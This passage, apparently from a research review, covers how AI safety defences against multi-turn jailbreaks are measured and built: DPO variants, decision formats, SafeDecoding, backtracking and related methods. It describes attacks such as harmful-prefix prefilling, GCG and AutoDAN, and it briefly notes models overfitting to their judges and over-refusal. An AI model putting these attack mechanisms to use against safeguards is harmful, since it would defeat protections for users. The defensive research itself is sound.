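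This unreliability makes it hard to measure how much a safeguard reduces helpfulness. If a model succeeds in 65% of conversations, a test needs about 1,400 independent conversations with the safeguard and 1,400 without it to have a good chance of detecting a loss of five points. The test must also compare conversations with the safeguard to conversations with the same model without it. If a model scores 90 on single messages, 65 in conversation, and 62 in conversation with a safeguard, the safeguard has lowered the score by 3 points, not 28.

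A safeguard might even improve ordinary conversations if it made models rely less on their own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their own wrong attempts. When Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies with "Acknowledged", ordinary conversations improved on average. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, and report a method that recovers much of the lost performance. All 15 of the models Laban and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop in performance may well be smaller now.

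Their tasks could also be used to test a safeguard for false alarms. Like some manipulation chains, they spread one goal over messages that reveal little by themselves, so a safeguard that reacts to this pattern is likely to flag them wrongly. Questions about snowballs are easy to recognize as harmless, though, so a harder test would spread out legitimate questions about medicines or computer security in the same way.

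### Scripts and attackers who adapt

The easiest way to test a safeguard against multi-turn attacks is to collect attacks that succeeded on the undefended model and replay the user's messages. This overstates the protection, because each message was written to follow a particular reply. If the defended model declines at the third turn, the fourth message may be a request to expand on something the model never wrote. The attack then fails, but a real user would have rephrased the request, retreated a little or started again.

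Choosing only successful scripts adds a second bias. Suppose 1,000 scripts each have a 20% chance of working, and researchers keep the 200 that worked. If they replay these on the same unchanged model, about 40 will work again. A safeguard that did nothing would therefore seem to cut the attack success rate from 100% to 20%. Researchers can detect this error by also replaying the scripts on the undefended model.

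An adaptive attacker who may start again several times gives a more realistic result, because real users adapt. Leong describes a case from May 2026 in which Claude refused to help draft a grant application for research on making a virus more transmissible, and the user turned to VPNs to reach less restricted models. A test of a single model would not record the user's switch to other models.

Scripts are still useful for checking whether an update has broken an existing safeguard, since every version is tested on the same messages. But when one adaptive attacker fails, a more skilled one may still succeed, so a measured attack success rate is best read as a minimum.

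### Errors by the judge

Most large tests use a model to decide which replies are harmful, and its mistakes become part of the result. Let h be the true share of harmful conversations, s the share of these that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly marks as harmful. The measured rate is then

measured rate = s·h + f·(1 − h)

If a judge catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly marks 2% of harmless ones as harmful, a safeguard that reduces the true rate of harmful conversations from 20% to 1% will appear to reduce it from 19.6% to 2.9%. The twentyfold improvement then looks about sevenfold, and about two-thirds of the conversations still marked as harmful are actually harmless. As safeguards improve, these false positives make up a larger share of the measured rate. Judges that mark each reply separately also have the same problem with long conversations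 as safeguards that check each turn separately.

If s and f are known, researchers can correct for them:

h = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

This works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake with and without the safeguard, which is doubtful because a safeguard changes what the replies look like. For example, it might produce more half-answers, which are hard to classify. Wang and colleagues counted replies that their judge labeled "controversial" as harmful, and a more lenient rule would have given different safety scores. They also trained their own model with rewards from a judge in the same family, so the model may have learned to satisfy this judge in particular. The best remedy is for people to label a random sample of replies from each condition.

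### Plotting safety against helpfulness

Researchers can plot each system as a point, with helpfulness, U, on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. Safety is 1 − H, the share of attacks that produce nothing harmful. A perfect system would be in the top right corner, and one that refuses everything would be in the top left. If a safeguard has an adjustable threshold, its different settings form a curve.

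The straight line from the undefended model to the top left corner is a useful baseline because refusing conversations at random is enough to reach it. In Wang and colleagues' single-prompt results, Qwen3-8B without the reminder gave safe replies to 69% of harmful requests and refused 5% of harmless ones. The reminder raised these figures to 84% and 13%. The reminder was crude but far better than chance, since random refusal would have had to reject about 52% of harmless requests to reach 84% safe replies.

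When the model could look up written safety rules, 97% of its replies were safe, but it refused 23% of harmless requests. Across this result and the two before it, safety rose steadily as helpfulness fell. After training, the model gave 99% safe replies and refused 4% of harmless requests, much better than that trade-off would predict. Part of that gain may come from the familiar judge and from training on OR-Bench prompts, but the example shows how easily a trade-off among a few methods can be mistaken for a limit on all of them.

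To look for the safe coherence ceiling, researchers would put the coherence score C on the horizontal axis instead and draw a horizontal line at the required level of safety. The ceiling is at least as high as the C score of the rightmost point on or above that line. If there is a real ceiling, the top right of the plot would stay empty even as researchers tried very different safeguards. Stronger attackers would lower the safety scores of existing systems, so points from different years belong on the same plot only if the systems faced the same attackers.

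The theoretical limit set by harmless conversations that look exactly like attacks has a definite shape on a plot of safety against helpfulness. With the 2% assumed earlier, it is

U ≤ 98% + 2% × H

This is a steep line from 98% usefulness at perfect safety to 100% usefulness at zero safety. It lies so close to the right-hand edge of the graph that only a test with an error well below one percentage point could detect it.

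## Training models to resist the pull of the conversation

Developers can try to train a model to resist multi-turn manipulation, using conversations in which it should have refused. This training changes the model's weights, so the model needs no extra software when people use it. The replies that the training corrects, and what it rewards instead, determine how much it helps and how many harmless requests the model then refuses.

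### Correcting conversations that went wrong

*X-Teaming* (2025) introduces XGuard-Train, a collection of 30,000 conversations for this kind of training. The researchers started from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 categories of risk and had several models work together to attack another model over about five turns. Where an attack succeeded, they replaced the harmful replies with refusals. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on 14,000 of the conversations, mixed with general instruction data. Fine-tuning has the same objective as a language model's original training. For a refusal with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on after a history h, it lowers

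loss = −Σ log P(yᵢ | h, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

which makes the refusal a more probable continuation of the conversation.

The attackers got a harmful answer to 80.5% of test requests from a Llama model fine-tuned only on the general data, and to 22.6% from one also trained on XGuard-Train. A stronger version of the attack, with more attempts and longer conversations, apparently raised the second figure to 52.2%. For Qwen, adding XGuard-Train lowered the rate from 79.2% to 40.9%.

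The researchers also trained both models on SafeMTData, an older and smaller collection. One well-known multi-turn attack then succeeded against Llama on 8.9% of requests, compared with 18.9% after training on XGuard-Train, but the new attack still succeeded on 49.1%. The researchers suspect that the model learned to recognise one style of attack from the older data. They have a competing dataset to promote, but the pattern fits their explanation. Training also reduced Qwen's accuracy on school mathematics, from 70% to 63% with XGuard-Train and to 33% with SafeMTData, while Llama's hardly changed with either.

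Preference training uses the bad reply as well as the good one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common version, takes a history h with a safe reply y⁺ and an unsafe reply y⁻, and lowers

loss = −log σ( β·log [P(y⁺|h) / P₀(y⁺|h)] − β·log [P(y⁻|h) / P₀(y⁻|h)] )

Here P₀ is the model before this training, β controls how sharply the loss reacts to a difference between the replies, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss falls as the safe reply becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. *RED QUEEN* (2024), which studies attacks in which the attacker conceals their aim over several turns, also uses preference pairs for its defence.

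In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) introduce MUSE-D, a defence that applies DPO to the middle of a conversation as well as the end. Their attacking program explores possible conversations as a branching tree and records, for each branch, the share of attempted continuations that ended in a harmful answer. If that share is above a threshold, the model's reply at that point becomes a training example, even if it contains nothing harmful. The model writes a safer version of that reply, and the two versions form a training pair.

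The table shows the share of harmful requests on which two attacks succeeded. The training conversations came from attacks on Llama-3-8B, so the results for Qwen2.5-7B show how well the defence carries over to another model.

| Model and training | ActorAttack | The researchers' own attack | Conversation quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, before | 14% | 36% | 7.14 |
| with ordinary DPO | 4% | 3.5% | 6.96 |
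| with MUSE-D | 1% | 1.5% | 6.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 57% | 78.5% | 7.96 |
| with ordinary DPO | 38.5% | 54.5% | 7.99 |
| with MUSE-D | 14.5% | 47.5% | 7.83 |

Most of the improvement on Llama came from DPO itself. MUSE-D made a bigger difference on Qwen, at least against ActorAttack. It also seems to have slightly reduced conversation quality. The main comparison doesn't test for over-refusal, which is the most likely harm from a method that corrects harmless-looking replies.

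### Which turn to correct

The simplest way to label a training conversation is to mark the whole conversation as harmful or harmless. Yan and colleagues object that this leaves out how each turn affects the next. Such labels can also teach a model to refuse at the wrong time.

Many multi-turn attacks open with a question that anyone might ask. Suppose a chemistry question opens 10% of attacks and 1% of ordinary conversations. In a training set made up half of attacks, 91% of the conversations that open with this question are attacks. In real use, if only one conversation in a thousand is an attack, about 1% of those that open with it are attacks. A model that learned from the training labels to refuse the question would then refuse about 100 honest users for every attacker.

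Applying the label only to the last reply avoids this but may teach the model to refuse too late, when it may already have given away most of the harmful information in pieces. Another problem is what Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, call a covariate shift, a mismatch between the conversations a model trains on and those it has later. The earlier replies in the training data come from a model that was giving in to manipulation. If training changes how the model handles early turns, the last turn of a real conversation will follow a history unlike any in the data.

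Guo and colleagues' solution is to judge a reply by where it leads. They take a conversation at a risky turn and generate two replies, r and r′. From each, they continue the conversation to its end and score the result for both harmlessness and helpfulness, giving R and R′. Training then lowers

loss = [ (1/η)·( log [P(r)/P₀(r)] − log [P(r′)/P₀(r′)] ) − (R − R′) ]²

where P₀ is the model from the previous round of training and all the probabilities depend on the history. The loss is zero when the odds of r against r′ have grown by a factor of e to the power η(R − R′). If η is 1 and the first reply leads to an ending that scores 2 points higher, its odds should grow about 7.4 times. An early refusal that makes the rest of the conversation useless loses points for helpfulness, and a small concession that leads to a harmful answer loses points for safety. In principle, this teaches the model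 when to refuse without anyone having to label the turns.

The attacker is another model, and the two train alternately for three rounds, in conversations of up to five exchanges. The training data include more harmless prompts than harmful aims. For Zephyr-7B, the final attacker's success rate fell from 74.5% to 23.5% of harmful aims. The success rates of two attacks not used in training also fell, one from 43.5% to 12.5% and the other from 57.5% to 19.5%. Conversation quality stayed about the same, at 6.76 before training and 6.78 after. By the researchers' count, the method processed about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone.

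Its effect on over-refusal is unclear because the paper's text and main results conflict. The text reports a 5.62% increase, but in the main results Zephyr's over-refusal rate on XSTest, the set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, fell from 28.3% to 23.1%.

Some researchers train models on single requests instead of conversations. Miah and colleagues use 400 requests, each with a preferred safe reply and a rejected one, and no harmless examples. They acknowledge that the link to multi-turn safety is an assumption of their theory and doesn't come from the data. If the assumption holds, developers wouldn't have to label individual turns, which is difficult. But this training gives a model no practice in distinguishing a harmless early question from one that begins a manipulation attempt.

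### A decision before every reply

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. An attacker can exploit this by leading the conversation to a point where the model would naturally open with a helpful reply, because the rest of the answer tends to follow from the opening. The paper's defence uses those first tokens for an explicit decision about whether to help. At every turn, the model writes one line about what the user really wants and whether helping could cause harm, then a line with either COMPLY or REFUSE, and then its reply.

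A fixed format makes the decision easy to reward. Each training conversation grows from a starting point that the researchers know to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can check the model's final decision:

reward = 1 if the decision is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise

Without the second condition, a model could earn the reward by deciding to refuse and then writing nothing. In another version, a second model judges the reply itself, and the defender has a third option, SAFE-REDIRECT, which steers the user towards something harmless. Both versions use reinforcement learning, in which the defender responds to the same scripted conversation 16 times and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. Half of the conversations are attacks of five kinds, and the rest are ordinary multi-turn chats.

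Ma and colleagues also trained other defences on the same data, so this is the fairest available comparison of the methods described so far. In the table, "Safe" is the share of attacked conversations that ended in a safe reply, averaged over five test sets. "Over-refusal" is the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen3-8B, safe | Qwen3, over-refusal |
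|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Fine-tuning on safe replies | 75.9% | 14.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
| MUSE-D | 67.2% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 20.4% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| Decision format, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
| Decision format, rule as reward | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |
| Decision format, judge as reward | 92.9% | 21.6% | 87.6% | 16.8% |

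MUSE-D and MTSA did no better than ordinary DPO on Llama and about five points better on Qwen3, where MTSA greatly increased over-refusal. So correcting particular turns may matter less than the original papers suggest. But Ma and colleagues were testing rivals to their own method, and four of the rival methods had no noticeable effect on Qwen3 until the researchers changed the published settings or data. They also used a fixed set of attacks, whereas MTSA's attacker is supposed to improve along with the model.

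The decision format was the safest on both models, and on Qwen3 more than half of the rule-trained version's gain came from the instructions alone. On a second set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, from *Beyond Over-Refusal*, the rule-trained version refused 54.4% on Llama, up from 30.0%, and 56.8% on Qwen3, up from 15.6%. Ma and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness modest, which is hard to accept for prompts like these. Conversation quality fell on Llama, from 6.20 to 5.86 with the rule and 5.21 with the judge, but rose on Qwen3.

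To find out which part of the format mattered, the researchers retrained Llama with parts of it missing. Safety fell most when they removed the decision, even though the model still assessed the user's intent before replying. It fell on every test set, and on attacks written by people it fell below that of the undefended model. Assessing intent therefore did little good unless the model also had to commit to a decision. Removing the assessment but keeping the decision reduced safety much less, though over-refusal rose.

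In another test, they overwrote the model's deliberation with one that ended in a decision they chose. A forced REFUSE made even the untrained models completely safe on 104 attacked conversations. A forced COMPLY made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained models still gave far more safe replies than the untrained ones. Training had apparently changed how the models wrote the reply as well as how they decided.

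When Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all the turns instead of only the last, the model became less safe but refused fewer harmless requests. Their explanation is that most turns in an attack are harmless, so rewarding each one mainly teaches the model to comply. This may not contradict MUSE-D's emphasis on early turns, because MUSE-D selects the turns that tend to lead to harm, while Ma and colleagues spread the reward over all of them. Their tests judge only the final reply, so they would miss harmful content the model gave in earlier turns.

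These tests used scripted attacks, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attackers, so attacks probably succeed more often in practice. Even without adapting, scripts written by people succeeded between 25% and 42% of the time against the four trained versions.

The training data also contain no suspicious conversations that end in a harmless request, like the one where the refund customer returns an unused lamp. Every training conversation is either an attack or an ordinary chat, so the model can earn its reward by judging the conversation as a whole, without checking whether the latest request is acceptable.

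### Training against inertia

All these methods teach a model to refuse. Another approach is to weaken the model's tendency to continue from its earlier replies whether or not they were right, since this tendency makes chains possible.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines "contextual inertia" as a model's tendency to keep to its previous reasoning when new information has made that reasoning wrong. The researchers found that final answers were about as similar to the replies just before them when the earlier conversation was leading to a wrong answer as when it was leading to a right one. When the final answer was wrong, a judging model traced 70% to 90% of the errors to earlier replies. This share is for problems that the models could usually solve from a single message, so it leaves out most cases where the problem was too hard.

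Their remedy uses the model's own performance on single messages as an anchor. They merge everything the user said into one message, and keep a conversation for training only if the model solves the merged version more often than the original. During reinforcement learning, the model's final answer in the conversation, with tokens m₁ to mₙ, earns

R = V + α·S, where S = [ Π P₀(mᵢ | merged message, m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁) ]^(1/n)

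V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. S is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the original model would give to each token of the answer if it had read only the merged message. This is 1 divided by the perplexity, so an answer with a perplexity of 4 gets an S of 0.25. The weight α is small, so correctness counts most.

The researchers trained only on school mathematics. They tested the models on problems where the user added details one at a time or corrected earlier mistakes, and also on writing code. The average scores, from 0 to 1, were:

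| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With single-turn anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.540 | 0.659 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.652 | 0.731 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

Training on conversations with a reward for correct answers produced between 60% and 88% of the improvement, and the anchor added the rest. The anchor may be more valuable where nobody can check the answer, because a version of the training without V did nearly as well.

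After training, the models' final answers stayed close to their earlier replies when those had been helpful, and moved further away when those had been misleading. The e-reader assistant and the refund bot need this kind of selective self-consistency. The training also did little harm to other uses of context. When the models had to summarise very long material that arrived over several turns, three of the four improved and the fourth did about as well as before.

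Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, study a similar problem in agents, models that carry out a task in steps, such as navigating a maze or shopping on a website. They use "conversational inertia" to mean a model's tendency to imitate its previous replies as if they were examples to follow. They looked for it in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it writes a new one. Tokens in a new reply drew heavily on tokens at about the same position in earlier replies, which suggests copying. As the context grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same.

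Their training method, Context Preference Learning, needs no correct answers. At each step they have the model choose an action twice, once with a long history and once with a short one. If the choices differ, the pair goes into the DPO loss given above, with the short-history action as y⁺, the long-history action as y⁻ and the short history as h. This assumes that the action chosen with less history shows less imitation.

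Wan and colleagues report a gain of 7.6 points for Qwen3-8B over eight tasks, but this combines the effects of training and a better way of cutting the conversation history. When the history reaches 12 rounds, their software deletes all but the latest and lets the history grow again. This raised the average score from 64.9 to 68.9 without any training, and training added another 3.6 points. Across four ways of managing the history, training added between 2.0 and 4.6 points on Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the score by less than one point.

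The main experiments in both papers measure success at tasks and include no harmful requests, so whether either method would make a model safer is conjecture. There is reason to expect some benefit from anchors, because merging the user's messages would put a split-up goal back together. A model that would refuse the merged request could then learn to refuse at the end of the conversation too. But in many chains the harmful content comes from the model's replies, which the merged message leaves out. The merged message would also keep any false context the user had given.

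Training against inertia could also make a model easier to manipulate. An early refusal is part of the history that the model learns to set aside, and a user who argues against it looks much like a user who corrects a mistake. In Chen and colleagues' data, the user's corrections are always right, so a model trained on it might give up a sound refusal too readily. Context Preference Learning also teaches the model to act as if it had seen only recent turns, which could make it miss the earlier steps of an attack or earlier signs that a user is in distress. Researchers could test for both effects by running the trained models through multi-turn attacks, including some in which the model refuses at first.

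### The same answer under pressure

Google DeepMind's *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) teaches a model to answer a request in the same way whether or not it comes with flattery, pressure or other manipulative wording. In the main version, the model first answers a plain request x₀, and this answer, y, becomes the target for the altered versions of the request. Training lowers

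loss = −Σ log P(y | x), summed over the altered versions x

Since the model writes its own targets, developers don't need to prepare new ideal answers each time the model changes. A second version trains the model so that its activations on the altered request match those on the plain one. The two versions reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on answers protected better against jailbreaks, while training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests.

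This kind of consistency is different from self-consistency, and the two can conflict. Consistency training compares a model's answers to different versions of one request, usually in separate conversations. A refund bot trained this way would decline to refund the old television whether the customer asked plainly or told a moving story. If developers also treated the three earlier refunds as pressure, the bot would decline after those too, which would be inconsistent with its own recent decisions.

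To extend the method to whole conversations, developers would have to decide which parts of the history should not affect the model's response. If they trained the model to ignore too much, it would treat every message as the first in the conversation.

The target answers are also only as good as the model that wrote them. If a model already handles the plain request badly, the training spreads that behaviour to the other versions. This may partly explain a finding by Africa and Mani (2026), reported in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), that consistency training can make existing misalignment worse.

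### Refusing less

Some of the over-refusal that safety training causes may come from the wording of the examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) splits each safe reply in the training data into a refusal statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, and a rationale that explains the problem. The researchers found that the refusal statements contributed to wrongful refusals because their standard phrases encouraged models to react to superficial features of a request instead of its meaning. Models trained on the rationales alone refused fewer harmless requests and only rarely became less safe.

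Stock refusals are common in safety data. The 400 preferred replies in Miah and colleagues' training set contain only 222 different refusals, with a median length of 14 words. Longer explanations might suit conversations better, because explaining what is wrong with a request gives the model something more specific to be consistent with later. In Jordan's experiments, the effect of a refusal seemed to depend on what it had ruled out, which makes this plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it.

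The reward can also discourage over-refusal directly. In Wang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Safe Context Learning, the model decides whether to look up written safety rules before it answers. The rules are in a separate document with 107 entries in 21 categories. The researchers wanted to avoid teaching the model to associate the rules with refusal, which they think happens when training examples recite rules and then refuse.

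Training has two stages. The model first imitates a larger model's answers, some with lookups and some without. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where a safe reply to a harmful request scores 1.5 points. For a harmless request that looks alarming, a safe reply scores 0.5 points and helping adds another 1.0, so the model gets the full 1.5 only if it helps. The researchers subtract 0.4 points for each faulty lookup and give no points if the model invents a rule it never looked up.

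During this stage the model began to look up the rules too often. When most of the sampled replies contain a lookup, they dominate the training even if they score no better than direct answers. Wang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each reply's influence by a weight based on how rare its type is:

weight = (G/N)^τ ÷ the average of this quantity over the group

G is the number of replies in the group, N is the number of replies of the same type (with or without a lookup), and τ sets the strength of the correction. If 12 of 16 replies use a lookup and τ is 1, each of those 12 gets a weight of ⅔ and each of the 4 direct answers gets a weight of 2, so the two types have the same total influence.

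For Qwen3-8B, training by imitation alone produced 97.2% safe replies to harmful requests, but over-refusal was 15.0%, compared with 4% at the end of training. Reinforcement learning helped most on the hard part of OR-Bench, where it cut refusals of harmless prompts from 43.8% to 5.2%. A rival method, which trains on reasoning that includes the rules, produced 91.2% safe replies and 18.9% over-refusal.

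By contrast, the harmless examples for the decision format were ordinary chats, which may be why that method did so badly on prompts that merely look dangerous. Wang and colleagues included many such prompts and rewarded the model for answering them. They call their method "multi-turn" because the model exchanges messages with the lookup tool, but they tested it only on single requests, not on manipulation chains. Combining the two approaches would mean rewarding a model for helping with an innocent request at the end of a suspicious conversation.

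OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that focuses on whether the model's output is safe rather than whether to accept or reject the request, so the model can give the harmless part of an answer instead of refusing outright. The researchers compared this method with refusal training in two otherwise identical models, and also in two released models, o3 (refusal training) and GPT-5 Thinking (the new method). The released models differed in many other ways, but the researchers report broadly similar patterns in both comparisons. False claims of a benign purpose can still mislead a model trained this way.

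Partial help, such as the refund bot mentioning the manufacturer's warranty, disturbs a conversation less than a refusal does. The SAFE-REDIRECT option in Ma and colleagues' format has a similar purpose, but its results were mixed. On Qwen3, the version with this option refused fewer of XSTest's harmless prompts than the version without it, but was somewhat less safe. On Llama, both versions refused about the same number. The two versions also had different rewards, so the option may not explain the difference between them.

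Partial help also carries a risk in a manipulation chain, because a user may collect several partial answers that are each safe alone but together amount to the harmful one. Training that scores each reply separately would reward them all. To prevent this, developers would have to judge each reply by what it adds to the information the model has already given.

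## Changing how the model writes: decoding and steering

Developers can also intervene while the model is writing a reply. Some methods change decoding, the process of picking tokens, and others change the model's activations. Most still need some training, but they don't require the model to make every decision correctly at the start of a reply.

### Why a reply that starts badly continues badly

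The effect of a manipulation chain over several replies can also occur within a single reply, if the model starts to comply and then continues in the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) examined what they call shallow safety alignment, the weakness that *SHALLOWDEFEND* addresses, in which safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply.

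The researchers gave 330 harmful instructions to versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with and without safety training. The safety-trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Forcing the versions without safety training to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut their rate of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma.

The effect also works in reverse. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time, and given the first 40, it did so 57.0% of the time.

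The probability of a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, after a request x, is

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Training can make this product very small by reducing only the first factor. If the first factor is one in 10,000 and the second is 1, the model will almost never give the answer by itself, but it will always finish it if something gets it past the first token. Ordinary training does little to correct this, because people rarely write example replies that start harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal produces no harmful openings to penalise.

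Qi and colleagues therefore wrote such examples themselves. They fine-tuned the safety-trained Llama on ordinary instructions and on 256 harmful requests paired with replies that often began harmfully and switched to a refusal within 100 tokens. The attack then succeeded 2.8% of the time with five supplied tokens and 4.5% of the time with 40. On a test of general helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

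The researchers acknowledge that these training replies are not coherent text, because they break off in the middle of a harmful answer. Training on them makes the model safer by teaching it to become incoherent when it is partway through such an answer. This loss of coherence matters little if it happens only in harmful replies.

Later models have had the same weakness. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) that starting a model's reply with 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several openly available models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% after 100 tokens. Models trained to recover in the middle of a reply refused only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

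Better training can extend the protection further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO, the preference training described earlier, with a version that introduces the training data in stages. Both suppressed the tokens of unsafe replies beyond the opening, but the staged version did so much more strongly. Between tokens 20 and 100, its average suppression was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for ordinary DPO.

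### Reweighting the first tokens

If the opening of a response matters so much, software can make refusals more likely there. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) noticed that when a jailbreak works, the tokens that would begin a refusal are usually still among the most probable candidates. Their method raises the probability of these tokens.

It needs a second, more cautious copy of the model. To make one, the researchers had the model answer 36 harmful questions, kept the answers that refused, and fine-tuned a copy on them. When a user sends a message, both models compute probabilities for the first token of the reply. The software considers only tokens that rank near the top for both, extending the two lists until they have at least five tokens in common. It then gives each shared token x the score

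score(x) = P(x) + α·[P′(x) − P(x)]

where P is the original model's probability, P′ is the cautious copy's, and α is 3. After rescaling the scores to add up to 1, the software picks a token. It does the same for the second token, and the original model writes the rest alone.

Suppose α is 3, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.2, and the cautious copy gives them 0.5 and 0.4. "Sure" then scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, and "Sorry" scores 0.2 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.8. The reply will probably start with "Sorry", even though both models gave "Sure" the higher probability. Because α is greater than 1, the method exaggerates the difference between the models. This helps with harmful requests that make the cautious copy only slightly more likely to refuse, but it could also cause refusals that neither model would have made alone.

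SafeDecoding cut the success rates of six jailbreak methods against Vicuna-7B, a model with weak safety training, from between 40% and 100% to at most 9%. For Llama-2-7B, the highest rate fell from 32% to 4%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability marked out of 10, fell from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna and from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama. Generating each token took 7% longer on average for Vicuna and 3% longer for Llama.

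The success rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers counted any reply that contained a stock refusal phrase as safe. In 31 of 250 responses, the model refused at first and then agreed. That is 12%, a substantial share for a method that acts only on the opening of a reply, though Xu and colleagues call these cases rare. Most of Vicuna's replies to the six attacks still seem harmless, since a separate judge that rated harm from 1 to 5 gave them average scores between 1.08 and 1.44.

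All of these attacks used single prompts. In a manipulation chain, both models would receive the whole conversation, and both might treat the last request as harmless. P′ would then be close to P, so the formula would change almost nothing. Training the cautious copy on chains instead of direct questions might help, but it would bring back the problem of teaching a model when to refuse.

SafeDecoding leaves the context intact, so the refund bot could open with "Unfortunately" instead of "Of course" and still use everything the customer had told it. The bot would be inconsistent with its earlier behavior only where the new opening contradicted it.

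### Taking a reply back

A model may detect a harmful answer more easily after writing part of it. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) let the model abandon a partial reply and start again by writing a special reset token. The software shows the user only what follows the token, but the abandoned text stays in the context until the reply is finished, so the model can use it to write a safer version. If the software saves only what the user saw, the history for later turns won't include the abandoned text.

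In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples in which a partly written unsafe reply is followed by a reset and a safe reply. The loss excludes the unsafe part so that the model does not learn to write it. In the second stage, DPO trains the model to prefer resetting over finishing an unsafe reply, and to prefer finishing a safe reply over resetting and writing an unsafe one. The second stage was essential, since Llama-3-8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful test prompts after the first stage, compared with 49.9% after both.

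On 1,033 harmful prompts, Llama gave unsafe replies 5.2% of the time with ordinary training and 1.5% with backtracking. For Gemma-2-2B, the rate fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 6.68 to 7.12 with backtracking, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

The researchers also tried four jailbreaks. The first supplies a harmful opening for the reply. The second, GCG, searches for a string of characters that makes a harmful opening likely. The third, AutoDAN, automatically rewrites human-written jailbreak prompts. The fourth is an adaptive version of GCG that also tries to prevent a reset. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

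| Attack | Llama, ordinary | Llama, backtracking | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 85.0% | 2.6% | 50.4% | 11.6% |
| GCG | 62.5% | 16.5% | 77.0% | 32.0% |
| Adaptive GCG | 73.0% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 27.5% |
| AutoDAN | 84.0% | 37.0% | 82.0% | 60.0% |

The adaptive attack did little better than ordinary GCG, probably because it had to keep a reset unlikely at every token of the harmful answer. AutoDAN beat it on both models without using knowledge of the defence. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN's long prompts were unlike anything in the training data.

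Backtracking also helps against users who try the same prompt again. With random sampling, the ordinary Llama gave an unsafe reply to 14.4% of the harmful prompts on one attempt and to 66% within ten. With backtracking, the figures were 2.8% and 16%. If every prompt had been equally likely to fail on each independent attempt, the ten-attempt figures would have been 79% and 25%, so in both cases the failures were concentrated on certain prompts.

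On harmful prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful token, and the system produced useful text about 12% more slowly. Llama reset on many prompts where its reply so far was safe, but slightly discouraging resets removed most of the delay with little loss of safety. The model almost never reset during ordinary tasks, so most users would not notice a difference.

Discarding a whole reply is wasteful if only a small part of it is harmful. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) presents a method that can go back to any point in the reply and replace only the unsafe part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method. The model writes a token identifying the problem and another giving the number of tokens to delete. The software deletes them and the model continues, so removing one offensive comment need not mean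 discarding several pages of working code.

To train this, they insert a harmful passage into a good answer and teach the model to remove it. In a second stage, another model judges complete replies and assigns rewards:

| What happened | Reward |
|---|---|
| Safe reply, nothing deleted | +1 |
| Harmful text deleted, good continuation | +1 |
| Harmful text deleted, poor or unsafe continuation | −0.2 |
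| Harmless text deleted | −0.5 |
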